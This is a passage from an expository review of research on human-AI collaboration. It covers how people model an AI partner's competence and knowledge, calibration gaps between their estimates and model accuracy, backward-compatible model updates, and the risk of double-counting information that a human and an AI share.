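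Participants who never saw the real scores estimated that an AI got 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but that another person got only 0.8 more. They also expected an AI's performance to vary less between topics than a person's. Those who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates within the first four to six sets. Even after all 16, they still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people. These estimates concern competence, and the participants never worked with their partners, so this study does not link better models to better joint work either. (The next section looks at the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.)

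### Ability alone and ability with an AI

The main recent evidence linking how well people model an AI to how well they work with it comes from Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with an AI chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people working alone answered about 56% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%.

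Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. They measure synergy against the person working alone, which is a weaker standard than complementarity. Still, adding the gains to the 56% that people scored alone gives about 85% and 79%, more than either the person or the AI achieved alone. These sums are approximate because the gains are adjusted for question difficulty and user ability. The two models' solo scores differed by 32 points, but the gains they produced differed by only 6.

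In *ChatBench* (2025), a dataset of 7,336 conversations with the same two models, a model's accuracy alone also did not predict how well its users did. The two studies may have used the same data, so this may not be independent support.

To compare people fairly, Riedl and Weidmann had to allow for some questions being harder than others. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

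P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Riedl and Weidmann model each person as having two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with the AI (κ). For example, suppose two people both have a θ of 0, so each has a 27% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 alone. If the first has a κ of 2 and the second a κ of 1, their chances with the AI are 73% and 50%, even though a test taken alone would not distinguish between them.

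Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the model's predictions improved when it allowed separate abilities for working alone and working with the AI. The improvement was about five times its standard error, which suggests that a single ability is not enough to explain performance. The two abilities are still related, because people who did well alone also did best with the AI, although weaker participants gained more from it.

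### Theory of mind in what users write

Riedl and Weidmann then looked for what distinguishes people who do well with an AI. According to *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by a company with its own tool for evaluating collaboration with AI, they searched users' messages to the chatbot for signs of theory of mind. These include saying "I'm a beginner in physics", pointing out something the AI might not know, and asking whether it could be wrong. Writing "answer this question" without including the question doesn't count. By this measure, the programmer would score well if she told her coding agent that the payment provider sometimes sends the same notification twice because she realised that nothing in the code mentions it.

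Users who showed more theory of mind did better with the AI, but no better alone. The AI also gave better responses at moments when a user took its perspective more. A stable trait such as education or intelligence cannot explain why the same person does better on one question than on another, but effort or interest could, since both can vary between questions.

Riedl and Rosas use the same data to argue that the gains came from real interaction. Their method, information decomposition, divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into information that only one source has, information that both have, and synergistic information, available only from the two together. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Neither result alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it, so all the information is synergistic.

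They argue by ruling out the alternatives:

- If users had only repeated what they already knew, one ability would have been enough to explain their results.
- If users had only copied the AI, they would not have improved on questions that it could not answer alone. They did improve on these, with an estimated effect of 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01).
- If the user and the AI had only known the same things, the gains would have shrunk on hard questions. Instead, users changed a wrong answer to a right one on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest.

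The last comparison is weaker than it looks because people get fewer easy questions wrong, so they have fewer answers to correct. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when a conversation reminds a user of something they already knew, even if the AI contributed no new facts.

They add that users with no measured theory of mind got no benefit from the AI. The estimated effect for them is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit, but also with one nearly as large as the 0.80 that users gained on questions the AI could not answer. If these figures are in log-odds, the usual unit in item response models, a gain of 0.80 would raise a 40% chance of a right answer to about 60%, while the interval allows anything from a fall to 22% to a rise to 57%. "Zero" theory of mind must mean the bottom of the scale here, since the average user gained a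 lot. The wide interval suggests that few users scored near it.

### Other explanations

The finding about theory of mind is a correlation. Riedl and Weidmann observed how people wrote to the AI, without randomly assigning any of them to take its perspective. Riedl and Rosas describe a randomized experiment, but with AI agents in place of people. In groups of ten, the agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Groups told to think about what the others might do coordinated more stably. This is little evidence about whether the same advice would help a person working with a chatbot.

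The measure may also reflect clear writing. Someone who states the question, their own level and the format they want has written a good prompt, whether or not they thought about what the AI knows. Theory of mind did not predict scores for people working alone, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. They were answering multiple-choice questions and had nobody to write to, so a measure of clear writing would also predict success only with the AI.

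General social skill may also explain why some people work better with AI, and Riedl seems to accept this. He told Northeastern University that "there's no special AI skill" and that what helps is "good old-fashioned soft skills". This is consistent with the finding, since social skill may include considering what a partner knows. But social skill also includes politeness, patience and a willingness to ask again, any of which could improve a conversation with a chatbot even if the person doesn't model the chatbot better.

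A theory of mind test separate from the conversation would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also tell a random half of users what the AI does and does not know, then compare the two groups' results.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and the effect could be smaller or larger with today's systems. If a newer system asks for missing information, the user has less need to anticipate what it lacks. But an agent that works alone for hours on an incomplete request can go much further wrong than a chatbot answering one question.

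### Modelling human teammates

An earlier study of human teams measured more directly whether people model what their partners believe. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022), 145 people in 29 teams of five had to identify the culprit in an art theft. Each person saw one clue common to the whole team and one private clue. Teams had five minutes to discuss the case by text message before each member gave an answer. Together, the clues made the culprit obvious, but people did not know which of their clues the others had.

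Afterwards, the researchers simulated a software agent for each person. The agent saw the same messages as that person and kept separate models of the person's beliefs and those of each teammate they could exchange messages with. A number called α set the weight given to the teammates' beliefs. Suppose there are two suspects, and a player thinks the first is 60% likely to be guilty, while her teammate thinks 20%. If α is 0, she ignores her teammate and stays at 60%, and if α is 1, she gives both views equal weight and ends up at 27%.

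Agents that modelled both the player and the teammates fitted people's answers better than agents that left out either part. The agents matched people's answers most often when α was 0.45, but were most often right when it was 0.95. At 0.95 they were right in 77% of cases, compared with 66% for people. Westby and Riedl conclude that people model their teammates but make too little use of what they learn from them. However, the weight people gave their teammates is uncertain, because a different way of fitting the model gave an α of 0.95.

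One measure of theory of mind in the study explains 51% of the variation in team performance, but part of this link is built in, because the measure uses the players' final decisions as well as their messages, and team performance is the share of those decisions that were right. A second measure avoids this problem by using only the first quarter of the messages. It explains about 8% of the variation, compared with roughly 3% for a standard test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. The teams contained no AI, so the study supports the idea that modelling a partner's beliefs helps people work together, but doesn't show whether this is also true with AI partners.

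### Competence, beliefs and goals

These studies measured different kinds of model that people form of an AI partner, and only some measured the results of joint work. They are often cited together as evidence that people need a good model of their partner.

| Study | What people modelled | Link to joint performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | The AI's competence | Tested in a game |
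| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | The AI's competence and its exact answers | Not measured |
| Kelly and colleagues | The AI's competence, compared with a person's | Not measured |
| Riedl and Weidmann | What the AI knows and needs to know, judged from users' messages | Correlation |
| Westby and Riedl | Human teammates' beliefs | Correlation, in teams without an AI |

The evidence is strongest for modelling an AI's competence, because the researchers changed Marvin's errors and measured the effect on workers' earnings. The evidence on modelling what an AI knows is more realistic, since people conversed with real systems, but what caused the results is less certain. Modelling an AI does not always help. Westby and Riedl cite Fügener and colleagues (2022), who identified situations where it did not help people but where an AI that modelled its human partner was useful.

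The two kinds of model also help at different points in the work. A programmer who knows that the agent does badly on code where two processes run at once can use this after the patch arrives to decide whether to read it. If she realises that the agent has never seen the payment provider's rules, she can include them in her request and get a better patch. Someone could be good at one kind of modelling and bad at the other.

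None of the five studies measured whether people attributed goals to an AI. Goals matter most with agents that choose how to pursue them, but Marvin and Vicki only gave answers, and the chatbots only helped people answer test questions. The studies therefore didn't test whether a programmer gets better results from a coding agent when she understands what it is trying to achieve.

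## The gap between what an AI can do and what people believe it can do

People who know when an AI fails can reject its output in those cases, but many people misjudge what an AI can do. In the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues, participants still rated the better AI systems above equally accurate people after seeing the real scores 16 times. Such misjudgments, which are not always harmful, reflect a gap in information about the partner. This differs from a gap in information about the case at hand, where one partner can see facts that the other cannot.

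### When a wrong estimate is costly

With the payoffs used earlier, merging a patch is worth 50p − 40 to the programmer and declining it is worth −5, so she should merge when p is above 0.7. She decides using her estimate of p, but her payoff depends on the true value.

| True chance that the patch is good | Her estimate | What she does | Value of her choice | Value of the best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
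| 0.60 | 0.80 | Merges | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | Declines | −5 | +2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | Merges | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

Her estimate is off by 0.2 in every row. She loses something only when the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of 0.7, and she then loses 50 times the distance between the true value and 0.7. The size of her error doesn't otherwise affect the loss, so she would still have lost 5 if she had put the first patch at 0.71.

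An error that is harmless for one decision can matter for another. Suppose she can also read the patch first, at a cost of 7. She should then merge unread only when p is above 0.8. In the last row, reading would be worth −0.75, and merging unread leaves her 1.75 worse off than that. Her estimate was good enough for choosing between merging and declining, but too high for deciding whether to read the patch first.

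A gap between an agent's ability and a user's estimate of it can even make a better agent worse to work with. Suppose a user's old agent wrote good patches half the time. She estimated 65%, which was still too low for her to merge them, so she declined them all and got −5 each time. The agent's developer then releases a new one whose patches are good 60% of the time, and she estimates 80%. She starts merging them and gets −10 on average.

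Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a similar result from a more general model. A worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project, and therefore how many projects to take on. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a larger AI improves their joint results. If the worker overestimates it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range of sizes a larger AI makes the joint results worse. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits from a larger one, but more slowly. This is a theorem about an idealized worker, and Qi and Wang do not test it on data.

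### Scoring people's estimates

To measure the gap, researchers need a score for how well estimates fit the facts. A common one is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by the confidence that someone gave them, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average these differences:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |average confidence − accuracy|.

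A programmer can have a perfect calibration error of 0 without knowing which patches to doubt. In the earlier example, 48 of the agent's 50 web patches and 32 of its 50 billing patches were good. If she gives every patch an 80% chance of being good, her calibration error is 0, because 80 of the 100 are good. A second score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well her estimates separate good patches from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Her AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. If she gave the web patches 95% and the billing patches 65%, her calibration error would be 0.01 and her AUC 0.75.

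Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both scores to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

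Each participant then saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
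| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the two error columns. It was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM2, mostly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. It was only 0.024 for GPT-4o, partly because that model was itself underconfident. For all three models, people were close to guessing when they tried to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better on it.

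People may overestimate the models' accuracy less in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would have overestimated GPT-4o's accuracy by 17 points in the experiment and underestimated it by 5 points on the larger sample. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor AUC scores as easily, because a person could have ranked the answers well whatever average accuracy they assumed.

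### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations that 179 people read. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34.

People were most confident in answers that came with "sure" and least confident in those that came with "not sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A coding agent's three-paragraph explanation of why its patch is safe may reassure a programmer more than a single line would, without giving her a better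 reason to merge it.

Steyvers and colleagues also used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it happened to match. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. The results for the other two models also improved. The researchers chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best scores on the same data, which makes these results look better than they should. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, still clearly lower than with the default explanations.

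Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they did not know what to replace the doubtful ones with. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer, and chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The programmer, by contrast, can write her own fix, so a better estimate of p is useful to her even if she could not have repaired the agent's patch.

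It is unclear why a model writes more confidently than its own probabilities justify. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possibility is that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces text that fits that answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains information about how likely its answer is to be right, but that this information lies along a different direction from the one that controls its stated confidence. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so the stated confidence can change while the internal estimate stays the same. When the researchers read off the internal estimate and adjusted the model's activity to match, its stated confidence became much more accurate. They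 tested this only on questions whose answers can be checked.

GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and newer models are not reliably better calibrated. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step were well calibrated on two older tests, including the source of Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The models were overconfident on harder, newer tests, with typical confidence above 85%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. However, two models beat the human tester on a score that combines accuracy and calibration.

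Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, argues that no model can always be right, so a realistic aim is for a model to report its chance of being right in a way users can rely on. All these tests measure the models' confidence, not their users'. They show that the models' confidence is still poorly calibrated on hard questions, but not whether today's users interpret a model's explanations any better than users did in 2024.

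### From a few answers to untested tasks

The programmer will often have to judge the agent on a kind of work she has never seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from what a model gets right or wrong to what else it can do. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law and logic puzzles.

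For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. So the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used these more often as the survey went on. The program succeeded often enough to show that people generalize in regular ways. For example, they may assume that a model that can do college physics can also do elementary mathematics, but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

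These assumptions suit human experts better than AI systems. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user may use the first model only for arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects.

Suppose there is one question in each subject. As with the patches, a right answer scores 10, a wrong one −40, and a question the user keeps for herself −5. With the first model, her total is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0. With the second, it is 10 + 10 − 40 = −20, although the second model can answer everything the first can and more. If a wrong answer scores −10 instead of −40, her total with the second model is +10, and it is the better choice.

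Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would give them when mistakes did little harm, but could do worse when mistakes did serious harm, because a few good answers made people too confident in them. The researchers predicted which questions people would give each model from participants' judgments of an unnamed one; participants did not hand over any questions themselves. The largest models were from GPT-4's generation, so the ranking is out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on any particular model.

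In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people accepted or declined an AI's output on three different tasks, and their general impression of the AI carried over from one task to the next. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This happened even though the tasks were as different as grammar checking and travel planning, and the AI's accuracy on one did not predict its accuracy on another. A programmer who has just seen an AI write several good web patches will probably start out too optimistic about its billing patches.

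*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of error affects how much people rely on AI. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

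Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the same error rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. This comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do it. Still, it fits with the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people adjust too little to what they see.

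Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such errors are more surprising and leave users less sure how well the tool will perform. The difference was only about a cent and could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may accept a tool with unusual weaknesses as long as they can clearly see what those are. A calculator, for example, is quite unlike a person but easy to predict.

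### Whether experience closes the gap

If a system's confidence is consistently misleading in the same way, users might learn to correct for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 trials. In each trial, participants saw moving dots in different colours for one second. An AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, and participants judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants decide. They learned immediately whether their judgment was correct.

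The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was related to its accuracy differently in each. In the standard group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was 75% in the overconfident group and 25% in the underconfident group. In the last group the relationship was reversed, so the AI was usually right when its confidence was low. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of trials correctly in any group.

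| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with two quantities. Baseline trust (b) is how far a person believes the AI regardless of its stated confidence, and confidence sensitivity (w) is how strongly that stated confidence affects them. If the AI states a confidence c, the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right follows from

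log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

After each trial, the person compares v with what happened (g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts both quantities in proportion to the error:

new b = b + α · (g − v)

new w = w + β · (g − v) · log(c / (1 − c)).

The learning rates α and β set the size of the adjustments, and each can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

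The typical participant started with a baseline trust, b, of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, and so believed that an AI that stated 50% would be right 65% of the time and one that stated 90% would be right 89% of the time. If the overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, at the average learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimate for its errors (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w). The next time the AI states 90%, the person puts its chance of being right at 82%. By the last trial, average b among participants who worked with the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, so when the AI stated 50%, they put its chance of being right at only about 13%.

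The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. By that measure, 44% of the reversed-signal group did not learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% of each other group. The non-learners' sensitivity fell to about zero, so they ended up ignoring the signal rather than continuing to believe the AI when it was confident. The learners' sensitivity became strongly negative. When the AI was wrong, the learners had adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the non-learners.

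So people can correct for an AI that is always too confident or too modest, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. Participants got complete and immediate feedback, and the AI was wrong half the time, which gave them about 25 errors to learn from. If 96% of the agent's web patches are good, the programmer will see only about two bad ones in 50. She may not find out about a bad billing patch until a customer complains weeks later, and by then she may not know which patch caused the problem.

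She also gets no feedback on patches she declines unless she tests them. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person supervising a machine may never learn whether it performs better than they do, because of how they verify its output and because they explore too little. A programmer can therefore underestimate an agent for longer than she would overestimate it, since if she merges too much she will see some of the failures.

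Without measurement, people may not be able to tell from experience whether an AI helps them. Qi and Wang describe a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They worked 19% more slowly with the tools, but afterwards still believed that the tools had saved them time. Coding agents have improved since then and may no longer slow programmers down, but programmers could misjudge the effect on their own work just as easily today.

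People can also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did. When the task was to work out which day comes two days after Monday, 21% used AI.

### Whether explanations close the gap

An explanation might let users judge whether an AI's answer is sound. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 users recruited online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because in earlier studies the AI had been so much more accurate than people that users would have done best to accept all its answers.

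Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person. Some explanations also gave reasons for the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure.

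People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without help. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's own answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the AI was unsure, also explaining the alternative answer made people agree with the AI less often but did not significantly improve their decisions. To benefit, they would also have had to find the right answer themselves.

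This seems to conflict with the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, but the two analyses make different comparisons. Berger and colleagues compare human-AI combinations with the better of the human or the AI alone. They found that the combinations did well when people saw both explanations and the correct outcomes, and badly when people saw explanations alone. Bansal and colleagues compare people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's confidence. Their participants learned after every item whether they had been right, and the explanations still did not help. A study in which everyone does well with AI help counts as a success for explanations with feedback in the first comparison, even if the explanations contributed nothing.

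The re-analysis therefore best supports a warning about explanations without feedback. The result for these is clearly negative and rests on 148 effect sizes, whereas the positive result for explanations with feedback rests on only 24, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. In three studies with data for each trial, people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals about its answers. An explanation may be one such signal, but users can learn how informative it is only by seeing whether the AI's answers turn out to be right.

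### When an update reopens the gap

What a user has learned about an AI can become false when the developer changes the AI. In the 2019 study where the game's AI partner, Marvin, was updated halfway through, workers did worse with a more accurate version that made new kinds of mistake. The researchers also describe a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate, but she does not know that its errors fall on elderly patients.

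Bansal and colleagues borrow a term from software engineering and call an update backward compatible if it gets right everything that the old version got right. For updates that fall short of this, they define a score:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

Suppose the old coding agent got 80 patches in 100 right, and the programmer had learned exactly which ones to merge. She earned 80 × 10 − 20 × 5 = 700. The new version gets 90 right, with a compatibility score of 0.9, so 72 of the 80 patches she merges are still good and 8 are now bad, while 18 of the 20 she declines would now be good. If she continues as before, she earns 72 × 10 − 8 × 40 − 20 × 5 = 300, less than half what she earned with the old version. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn 90 × 10 − 10 × 5 = 850. If the update to 90 good patches were fully compatible,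 she would earn 700 until she noticed the improvement, so she would never be worse off than before.

Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. The retrained model of hospital deaths described earlier had a compatibility score of 0.40. Bansal and colleagues also retrained a second kind of model, as well as models that predict reoffending and unpaid loans. These models scored between 0.53 and 0.76.

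To raise them, the researchers changed what the training rewards. Training normally minimizes a measure of error, L. They added a second term, D, which counts the new model's errors only on examples that the old model got right:

total = L + λ · D.

The larger λ is, the more the training avoids new mistakes. Developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The study tested small models that made yes-or-no predictions, so it does not show how well the method would work for a coding agent.

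The programmer can't control λ, but she can estimate the compatibility score. She could keep 20 faults that the previous version fixed correctly and give them to each new version. Two failures would suggest a score of about 0.9, although the estimate is rough with so few faults. The failures would also show her which kinds of patch to read again.

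## When the human and the AI have different facts about the same case

A user can know exactly how often an AI is right and still misuse its advice if she doesn't know which facts it already takes into account. Both partners often have private information, meaning facts about the case that the other cannot observe. A doctor notices how tired a patient looks, while an AI system can compare the patient's records with those of thousands of others. These differences give the two a reason to work together, but they also make the AI's advice harder to weigh.

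### Counting a test result twice

Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a patient has a certain disease at 0.7. The doctor has a test result that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. Within each of these two groups, the test result is independent of the AI's other evidence.

If the AI did not have the result, the doctor should factor it in. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The result multiplies these odds by 4, which gives 9.33 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. But if the AI had already used the result, the probability is still 0.7. A doctor who multiplies by 4 anyway counts the result twice. Among 100 patients like this one, she would expect 10 to be healthy when 30 are.

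She can also make the opposite mistake. If she wrongly assumes that the AI had the result, she stays at 0.7 and fails to use what she knows. She cannot tell from the AI's estimate whether it had the result, even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated. If she thinks the two situations are equally likely, her best estimate is about 0.80, which is too high if the AI had the result and too low if it didn't. To do better, she needs a model of what the AI knows, which might be as simple as a list of its inputs.

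The programmer has the same problem with tests. In the earlier example, 64% of the agent's billing patches were good. Suppose all the billing patches had passed the agent's own tests, and she now runs a test that good patches are four times as likely to pass as bad ones. If the agent had never run this test, a pass raises the chance that the patch is good from 0.64 to 0.88, above her threshold of 0.7 for merging. If it was one of the agent's own tests, the chance stays at 0.64 after a second pass, and she should still decline the patch.

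### What a second set of facts can add

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that Hemmer and colleagues identified differences in information and in capability as two sources of complementarity. An example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much different information can add. In the example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, because healthy people are far more common. If both flag it, the chance rises to 83.1%, which can justify a treatment that neither flag could have justified alone.

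This works only if the two flags are independent given the disease. If the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray the same way and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information, and the chance stays at 6.5%.

An AI's accuracy does not show how much it will add to what a person already knows. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how much it adds. Their example is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, who loses 100 if it rains and they don't have one, and 50 if they carry one and it doesn't rain.

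Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The sky is cloudy on 40% of mornings, and it rains after 60% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. One weather app only reports whether the sky is cloudy. Another warns the user whenever rain will follow a clear morning, and is otherwise silent. The table gives the user's average loss per day if she makes the best use of the information she has.

| App | Loss if she relies on the app alone | Loss if she also looks at the sky |
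|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 |
| Reports clouds | 14 | 14 |
| Warns of rain after a clear morning | 24 | 8 |

The first app is better than the second on its own, but it is useless to someone who can look out of the window, while the second reduces her loss from 14 to 8.

Guo and colleagues use real data to estimate the most that an AI could add to people's decisions. They train one program to predict the outcome from people's past decisions, and another to predict it from those decisions and the AI's output. They then compare how well an ideal decision-maker would do with each program's predictions, and the difference is their estimate. The same method can show how much people could add to the AI.

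The researchers also ran an online experiment in which people made decisions with different AI models. People's decisions improved more when the model had more of the information they were missing. They improved further when an explanation also showed which inputs that information came from. But the measure assumes that people use the AI's output ideally, and they often fall well short of that.

### When advice makes a doctor worse

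Amin and colleagues model a doctor who gets advice from an AI. The doctor and the AI each see part of a pool of equally informative facts about a quantity, such as how severe an illness is. The doctor knows how accurate she is and how accurate the AI is. Her only mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent of her own, which economists call correlation neglect, so she double-counts every fact they both see.

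In the example below, the doctor has ten facts about the patient, and her general knowledge of the illness counts as much as another ten. The AI has the same general knowledge. The last four columns give the average squared error, scaled so that the doctor's error when working alone is 100.

| Facts the AI has | Of these, facts the doctor also has | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, each fact counted once | Doctor with AI, shared facts counted twice |
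|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 133 | 87 | 93 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 133 | 95 | 106 |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 102 |
| 20 | 8 | 100 | 67 | 63 | 70 |

In the second row, the AI has one fact that the doctor lacks. If she used it properly, her error would fall to 95. Because she counts the other four facts twice, her error rises to 106, and she would do better without the AI.

Amin and colleagues prove that the AI cannot make the doctor's decisions worse if she has less than half of its facts. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. When she has nearly all of them, which in this example means more than 75%, the pair never does better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is.

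In the last row, the AI alone outperforms the doctor who counts facts twice, but a doctor who counted each fact once would still outperform the AI. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI systems keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, leaving the decision to the AI will eventually give better results.

If a more capable AI draws more facts from the same kinds of source, the share of its information that the doctor already has stays about the same. Access to a new kind of data, such as sensor readings, could change that share. The model is theoretical, and the researchers leave measuring the overlap in real settings to later work.

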